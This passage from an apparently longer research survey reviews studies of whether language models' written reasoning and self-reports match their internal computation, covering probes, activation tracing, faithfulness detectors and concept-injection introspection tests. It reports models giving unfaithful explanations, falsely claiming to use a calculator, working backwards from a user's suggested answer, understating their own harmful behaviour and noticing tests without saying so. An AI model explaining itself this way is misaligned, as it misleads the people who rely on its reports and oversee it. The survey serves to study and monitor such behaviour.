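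Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the end, outside the written reasoning. They took reasoning written without the item and added the item at the point where the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence had gone through the writing. The patient's sex changed what the model wrote, which changed the diagnosis, but the text didn't give sex as a reason.

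These findings involve harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and they don't refute Emmons and colleagues' results. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much work the influence requires. A model that has to think about something for many tokens will probably write about it, whereas a slight bias can be spread over many word choices. A complicated plan to deceive a tenant would be hard to carry out without writing some of it down, but a missing greeting needs no planning and could push a page of reasoning about leaks and wiring towards "urgent" without being mentioned.

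## Compare the explanation with the model's internal activity

Editing a chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on the text, but not what else the model computed while it was writing. Bürger and colleagues could tell that a patient's sex had influenced a diagnosis only by running the model many times with and without it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can, in principle, look for such an influence within a single response.

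### Three traced calculations

Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition and used the same method on three problems for which the model had written out its steps. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. Its activations showed it finding the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one of them, the model wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, so the statement was false regardless of its activations. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, though they accept that their method may have missed something. The guess may also have been an educated one, because the cosine of a random number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

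In the last problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. Features for 4 and 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, and these led to 0.8, which the model wrote down as the cosine. (The real value is about 0.76, if the angle is in radians.) The model's explanation described the wrong method, since it presented the final answer as calculated from the cosine when the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. It also left out the influence of the user's answer.

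When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always found that the root of 64 is 8 and finished with the correct answer. Varying the suggestion is an ordinary hint test, which anyone can run without seeing the activations. The trace also shows how the hint entered the calculation.

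The researchers point out that they had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find. Someone auditing an unfamiliar answer would not know which influence to look for. The trace also doesn't show why the model used the user's number, because the method doesn't trace attention.

### When the model settles on an answer

A circuit diagram covers one token at a time, and a reasoning model may write thousands. A probe takes much less compute to run over a long text. At any point in the reasoning, it can estimate which answer the model is likely to give, though it can't show how the model reaches that answer.

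Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained such probes on two large open models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They recorded each model's activations as it answered multiple-choice questions, cut each recording off at a random point, and trained a probe to predict which of the four options the model would eventually choose. On new questions, the probe gives each option a probability that changes as the reasoning gets longer. Probes that read only one token's activations did little better than guessing. The probes that worked combined activations from multiple tokens and learned which tokens to give the most weight.

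A probe might work out the answer on its own from the question, so the researchers also stopped the model at the same points and made it answer immediately. If that answer matches its final one, the model could have given it without writing the rest of the text. To find out what a reader could tell from the text so far, they showed it to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option, if any, the first model had settled on.

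On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the immediate answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor reading the text could do so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and generally improved together.

The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the course of the reasoning, while the monitor's rises from 10% to 95%. The monitor has gained 0.85 and the probe 0.15, so the score is the difference, 0.70. A score near zero means that the answer becomes predictable from the text about as fast as it does from the activations.

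| Model and comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| R1, immediate answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, immediate answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Difficulty made a large difference for R1 and a smaller one for GPT-OSS. How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probes were less accurate at the start of the reasoning in smaller models trained on R1's output than in R1 itself, presumably because the smaller models had to work out answers that R1 could recall. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that written reasoning mattered less when the task was easy for the model.

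Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but its text doesn't show this. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Before R1 wrote anything, the probe had already assigned more than 90% probability to its final answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the probe's prediction and the text changed to another answer.

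The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the evidence doesn't establish. A model that settles a question at once may still explain its answer accurately. The appearance of doubt is what misleads readers. In the "New World Order" question, the model goes through the options three times, and a reader who took this as a sign of a close decision would be wrong.

Moments when the text changes direction seem more informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90% or more from the start. In these responses, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a reconsideration or an announced realisation, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. That is reasonable on average, but a reader can't assume it of any particular step, since some occurred in the responses where the probe's confidence stayed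 high. The researchers also found no consistent link in timing. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's output on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the order seemed to be reversed.

### A step-by-step measure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared activations and text after every step of reasoning in nine open models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens. A model's final stage turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that stage to earlier layers too. They counted the model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it.

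The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 91.6% for a small version of R1 on MMLU-Pro. To check that the model used what the lens detected, the researchers removed the direction for the correct answer from the activations. In the most sensitive case, this changed whether the model was right on 55% of problems. That figure probably overstates the usual effect, because it comes from only 20 problems and the most effective of four removal strengths.

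Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, which they interpret as text written after the model had already committed to an answer. But a step belongs to this category if the lens and the text disagree and the lens reading barely changes, which could also happen if the lens failed to detect an answer that the text had stated. In 85% of the steps in this category, the researchers did not find that the lens had shown the answer two or more steps before the text did.

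There is better evidence that the model didn't need these steps. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points when the researchers replaced the text of such steps with other text, and it fell more when they replaced neighbouring or randomly chosen steps. Much of the text was therefore probably unnecessary, whether or not the model had already reached its answer.

Li and colleagues found less agreement between the lens and the text where written reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and question set. This appears to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, which found that text and activations moved together more closely on questions that needed reasoning. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. The agreement score also counts a step as agreement if neither the lens nor the text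 shows the correct answer, so a model can score well on a hard question by getting it wrong. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predicted the model's own answer, right or wrong, so they are the better guide to when that answer forms.

### Whether an early answer shapes the reasoning

An answer that a probe can find early may have no effect on what the model writes. An experiment on Gemma 2 9B tested this with four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. On three of the four kinds, they predicted the model's final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception was logical deduction. A study of controlled arithmetic problems likewise found that models had no answer after reading the question and computed partial answers as they wrote.

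The experimenter then took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and added the probe's direction to its activations, pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Stronger pushes changed the answer more often. GPT-4 sorted 69 of the responses to sports questions at the strongest setting. In 34 of them, the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, it correctly wrote that Frederik Andersen plays hockey and that crossing the blue line is a hockey term, but then judged that a sentence combining the two was implausible. In another 31, it supported the wrong answer with a false statement, such as that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball.

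The experimenter thinks the false statements show the model planning an argument for a predetermined answer. The main alternative is that the push corrupted the model's factual knowledge, and the model then reasoned honestly from false beliefs. The experimenter replies that random corruption would rarely produce the exact falsehood that makes an implausible sentence plausible. But the corruption doesn't have to be random. If the probe's direction partly represents the idea that a player and an action go together, the push could make the model write that bicycle kicks belong to basketball without planning an argument.

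The pushes were also close to the strength that makes the model's writing incoherent. As with the amplified circles in Llama, the experiment shows that an answer represented in the activations can control the reasoning, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the representation is at its normal strength.

Knowing that a model settled on its answer early also doesn't reveal what caused that answer. A probe might show that the housing association's model had settled on "urgent" before it wrote anything about wiring. The housing officer would then know that the written argument hadn't led to the answer, but still wouldn't know that the missing greeting had caused it.

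### Detectors of unfaithful reasoning

After tracing the cosine problems, the researchers asked whether unfaithful reasoning produces a common pattern in the activations that a classifier could recognise. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a detector based on this idea.

VERITAS uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how activations in a middle layer affect what the model later writes. The result is a list of words. The estimate is an average over many positions in ordinary text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of those positions add a lot of noise, and that they also had to filter out spurious words when they built an improved version of the lens.

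To train the detector, Wang and colleagues used questions that each had one chain of thought labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful. For each layer and stage of the reasoning, they averaged the difference in activations between the two across questions, then used the lens to find the words that best matched the faithful side. They measured how strongly each chain of thought's activations matched those words, and how the match changed across layers and stages. A simple classifier used these measurements to predict whether a chain of thought was faithful.

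The detectors are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful cases a detector gets right and the share of unfaithful cases it gets right. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five sets of questions, VERITAS scored 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1. The best alternatives for the same two models averaged 0.655 and 0.644, and a language model that judged only Qwen3's text averaged 0.575. But on three of the five sets for Qwen3, a simpler method came within four percentage points of VERITAS, though not the same method each time.

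A detector with a score of 0.75 would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains of thought are unfaithful and the detector correctly classifies three-quarters of each group. It would catch 75 of the unfaithful ones but also flag 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be wrong.

The result is also limited by its labels, which come from two existing benchmarks, FaithCoT-Bench and BonaFide. The accuracy figures measure agreement with those labels. If annotators assign labels by reading the reasoning, a detector may learn to recognise reasoning that looks sound, which is the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. If experimenters create unfaithful cases by planting hints, the detector may learn the signs of following a hint and miss other influences. VERITAS associated faithful reasoning mostly with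 words about the context of the task and, later in the text, about checking. It associated unfaithful reasoning mostly with words about explaining and reporting. These differences could reflect a different computation or a different writing style.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did not use such labels. They had five open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after written reasoning, and kept only the cases where the two answers agreed. They used a second network to break down the activations at the point of answering into features, and identified the features that were active both times. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, gives a score of 0.6. They treat a large fall as evidence of faithfulness, because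 it means the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the reasoning.

Removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the fall. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. So a method that only compares internal content can find a close match that has little to do with what drives the answer.

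One weakness of the test is that the shared features probably include some that simply promote the answer, since both runs are about to produce the same one at the point of answering. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability whatever the written reasoning contained. The comparison with unshared features doesn't rule this out, because features that promote the common answer would tend to be shared. The researchers also found that shared features with a large effect did not always appear in the written reasoning, so a high score doesn't mean that a reader would learn what drove the answer. Because they left out every question on which reasoning changed the answer, the test doesn't cover the cases where the written reasoning is most likely to matter.

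### Translate activations into text

Researchers use probes and detectors to look for things they have chosen in advance. A tool that described activations in ordinary language could also reveal things they had not thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a tool from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a description. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers trained both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

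The method needs the second copy because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what a set of activations encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. Instead, the method tests how well the second copy can reconstruct the activations from the description. If the description captures nothing about the activations, the second copy has no information from which to reconstruct them.

The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For instance, they included a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they used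 the tool than when they used the alternatives.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

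A description of activations is itself an explanation written by a language model, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, only for helping the second copy reconstruct the activations. Suppose the activations behind a repair request represent a leak and a decision to treat it as urgent, and the description adds that the model is worried about wiring. If "urgent leak" is enough for a good reconstruction, training would barely penalize the false detail. The two copies could also come to use a phrase differently from how a human reader would understand it.

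Even an accurate description of a model's internal activity may mention information that the model represented but didn't use, such as a loan applicant's religion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods, including changing the prompt.

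## Test whether the model has access to its own processing

Probes, circuit diagrams and translated activations let someone outside a model read its internal states. The model might also be able to read some of these states, because the forward passes that produce an explanation can use activations from earlier in the conversation. If it can't, careful questioning won't get it to report how it did a task, and any correct explanation it gives must come from another source.

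### Three sources of a correct report

Suppose the housing association's model marks a message urgent because it has no greeting, and gives that as its explanation. The explanation could still come from general knowledge. Plenty of text describes classifiers that rely on odd features, and a model trained on that text could guess that the missing greeting mattered, as could any other model given the same messages.

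The model's explanation could also come from a stored fact. The model may have learned during training that it treats messages without greetings as urgent, much as people can know they are bad with names without noticing each time they forget one. Or the model may have present access, meaning that the activations behind this decision also influence what it writes about the decision.

The difference matters to the housing officer because a stored fact about the model's habits is enough to predict how it usually handles messages, but will be wrong about a message it handled in an unusual way. The model could identify that exception only if it had access to its processing of that message.

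A model's report about its own processing may come from general knowledge, a stored fact about itself, or access to that processing as it happens. Experiments can distinguish these sources. If the report comes from general knowledge, another model should be able to give it equally well. Researchers can also change the activations behind a decision without changing the text. The report should then change if it comes from present access, but not if it comes from a stored fact.

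Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. It can come from stored facts or present access, but not from general knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example that only looks like privileged access. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and others then found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, regardless of the real setting, and that a different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

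### Predicting its own answers

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, a model had to name the second character of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", without writing out any reasoning first. If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

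Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new sets of questions, each model predicted itself better than the other model did:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
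|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it predicted Llama less well. More examples didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to make new predictions and any facts it had stored about its old behaviour would have been out of date.

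The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model would work out in its middle layers that its answer is "Fuji", then pick out the second letter, "u", in later layers. This would be present access, but only to the answer. Similarly, a model could predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would be odd by computing 95 and picking out the 5, and still have no information about how it computed 95.

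Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write, because working these out would take far more than one pass. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

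*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) also objects that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. A fair comparison needs a nearly identical model, and the paper's 21 open models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers from which training started.

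Researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, one grammatical and the other not. They measured each model's preference without asking it anything, by taking the difference between the log probabilities it gave the two sentences. They then asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them more closely than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

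The models mostly chose the right sentence, whether judged by their replies or by their probabilities. But the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the correlation with the twin's probabilities was about as high. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in random strings of words where there was no right answer to agree on. Their replies seem to have come from general knowledge of English. Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, so the two studies agree about models without that training and differ over what it can bring out.

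Users are more likely to ask a model whether it would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared such predictions with what models did in nine behavioural evaluations. A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well. The one consistent difference was that models understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. These results support the view that a model's predictions about itself come from general knowledge, with some bias in its own favour. They also agree with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that self-trained models had no advantage over outside ones.

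### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting an answer is different from reporting what went into it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested the second ability by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total:

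score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is an option's value on one attribute, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. They used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

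The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For untrained versions of the two models answering the same question, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

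The remaining explanations for a model's correct description of itself are stored facts about itself and present access to its own processing. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose in a certain way may also have disposed the models to describe themselves correctly, without any "looking inward".

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the experiment on open models, where the researchers could see what had changed. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to describe their choices.

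The researchers then removed the newly trained weights layer by layer. In the later version, the information about preferences was five or six layers closer to the input, perhaps early enough for the parts of the model that already put information into words to use it. They also measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that did not.

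So the accurate reports probably came from the same stored preferences that guided the choices. That is better than relying on a separate description, which could go out of date when the behaviour changed. But these preferences only reflect how the model generally chooses, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model could report when something else had decided a particular choice.

### Inserting a concept

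Researchers can test whether a model has access to its current processing by adding a pattern to its activations and checking whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's activations after a request to talk about a word such as "constellations", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

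Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. To pass, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the standard Claude models never reported an injected thought. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms.

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't answer yes more often. Random patterns worked less well than concept patterns, and had to be much stronger to get a reaction in 9 of 100 trials.

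These results are evidence that the model had access to its present processing, because the text was the same with or without an injection. But the access was unreliable and depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested, so newer models may do better. Lindsey also warns that models add details the experiment can't confirm, such as that the thought feels intense.

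Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for an explanation afterwards. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the text. The experiment also shows that access to earlier activations can produce a false report, because the model had not written the word.

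### Noticing without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

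The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple".

Even the correct guesses may not show that a model recognised the concept. An injected pattern also pushes the model to write about that concept, so the word may come up once the model has written enough. This fits the timing of Qwen's guesses, since the wrong ones appeared about 12 words in, while the correct ones took from 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in the middle or later layers.

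Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people fill in a plausible cause when they can't observe the real one. If they are right, a model would detect the anomaly through access to its current processing, but most of the names it gives would be its default answer.

Some of the apparent detection may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one layer without this problem, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of responses, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either of these, so some of the effect is probably real, but a test with only one yes-or-no question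 would have exaggerated it.

### What the prompt alone can explain

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) looked for ways models could pass such tests without special access. They began with an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations. After seeing some sentences with their group labels, the model labeled new ones with accuracy well above chance, which seemed to require information about its own activations.

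Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. In another version of the experiment, they defined the pattern using scrambled labels so that the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to about what always choosing the larger group would give. In the original version, the model had probably worked out what the sentences in each group had in common, which an outsider could also do.

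Concept injection avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. But an injection always makes the model's state unusual, so a model could pass by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections, although Lindsey's result had been replicated in both models.

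With only two options, that mistake is understandable, since neither described what had happened. The results were more telling when the researchers added a third option for a change to the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, even though both models had the sentence about the obsession in their prompts. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and their results varied with the wording, but no wording that reproduced Lindsey's result let a model distinguish the two kinds of change.

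The study supports, at most, the claim that the model can currently access a general signal that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues don't count that as introspection in the strong sense, because a rule that raised an alarm whenever activations got too large could produce the same reports without monitoring anything. A person judging explanations doesn't need to settle what counts as introspection, because such an alarm might be useful but would reveal almost nothing about how the model reached an answer.

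Smaller models may have even less access. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was how often a model rated an altered trial as more likely to have changed than an unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, and guessing would score 0.5. Yet probes, which Ferrara used on only two of the models, detected the alteration in the same activations with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration.

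*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the same gap for an injected state of pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and probes could still detect it where the model formed its answer. The model's reports of pain were no more frequent than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

By autumn 2026, researchers had begun to trace the mechanisms behind these reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own writing as a clue.

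Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. They did this with two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. About 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position.

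To test this, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one word with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The model usually named the position given by the router heads. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal output, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) had found a similar arrangement, in which signs of an injection switch off features that otherwise make the model deny that there was an injection.

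This is good evidence that the reports depend on the internal change, and therefore good evidence of present access. However, the conditions were favourable, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Performance also depended heavily on how they labelled the words. In trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in order, but only 13% of the time when they were digits in random order.

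The task may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a pattern into one of nine sentences as OLMo 3 32B processed them, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a probe could find the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the main training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, so the model had learned to report something that was already plain in its activations.

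Even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, probes could use such traces to identify the altered sentence more often than chance. A strong injection apparently leaves a trace that the network's structure carries forward, and the injection in the main test was four times the size of a typical activation. When Rubin and colleagues injected it a few layers later, the fully trained model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

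Natural, unaltered activations are closer to what an explanation would have to describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a given word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new value, and for neurons in late layers they were usually no better than chance.

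A model can use a stored fact to report its present state correctly, without access to the state itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. For example, if a neuron is usually active on words for food, a model can learn that fact and report high activity whenever it reads "bread", whatever the neuron is doing. Only an intervention exposes the bypass. Training on altered values reduced the problem, which shows that a model can gain access it did not have before.

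Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, explains why a model might lack access to its own processing. Many models send each token to a few of the specialised sub-networks, called experts, in a layer. A model may have 256 experts per layer, and nothing in its training text records which ones it used for the word "cat". People can learn to judge an arm's position by looking at it, but a language model in ordinary training never compares its reports about its internal states with the states themselves. Geiping found that models could learn to answer questions about their internal states when specifically trained to do so.

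### From an inserted concept to the method behind a sum

To explain correctly how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report two parallel calculations and how they combined. Detecting an injected thought requires much less, because the model only has to register that something is out of place, and perhaps where. Most of the time, it can't correctly name even the one concept that was injected.

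When a model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9, the feature for that pair of digits is normally active, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would not respond to it. The activity is also of normal strength and may matter for only one token, whereas Lindsey kept injecting the concept throughout the model's response.

If the model has no usable information about its method, it will give a default answer, as Qwen did with "apple". Carrying the one is a much more convincing default because it fits the question and gives the right total.

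None of this rules out a model having access to its method. The experiment with "bread" suggests that a model can use activations from an earlier turn when it explains what it did, so it could in principle use the features that were active when it computed a sum. But the experiments that found access to a model's own processing tested whether models could report an answer, an intention or a disturbance, not a method. To test access to a method, researchers would need a model that can add in two ways. They would have to switch it from one to the other by changing its activations while keeping the prompt and the answer the same. If the model's explanation changed to match, general knowledge or a stored fact could not easily account for the change.

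## What training does to the match between explanation and computation

Tang and colleagues, and Geiping, got better reports from models by training them on questions about their own internal states. Developers do not normally do this. A model learns to explain itself through the same training that teaches it everything else, and very little of that training depends on whether its explanations are true.

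### Why ordinary training neglects faithfulness

Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further with rewards. They reward correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, and on other tasks they reward responses that people prefer or that a model predicts people would prefer.

A reward for right answers doesn't depend on the explanation. If the housing association's model marks a dangerous leak as urgent, it earns the reward whether it mentions the wiring, the missing greeting or nothing. On hard problems, the reward does favour written reasoning that helps the model reach the answer, but that reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, such training at first made the model disclose hints more often, but the rate levelled off while it was still low.

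Rewarding a model for explanations that readers prefer could make its explanations less faithful, because a person comparing two explanations of the "urgent" label will probably prefer the false one about wiring to the true one.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a more basic problem, which is that both kinds of reward score each response separately. The explanation about wiring looks fine by itself. It looks wrong only next to the model's answer to the same message with "Good morning" added. They propose scoring related responses together. If a model gives responses y₁ and y₂ to inputs x₁ and x₂, training would try to maximise the average of

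φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where φ is 0 if the two responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. The housing model would score −1 if adding a greeting changed its label and its explanation had given no reason to expect that.

### Which side changes

The housing model could improve its score in two ways. It could change its explanation to mention the greeting, or it could keep writing about wiring and change its behaviour to stop using the greeting. Pres and colleagues call training for the first result self-description and training for the second self-alignment.

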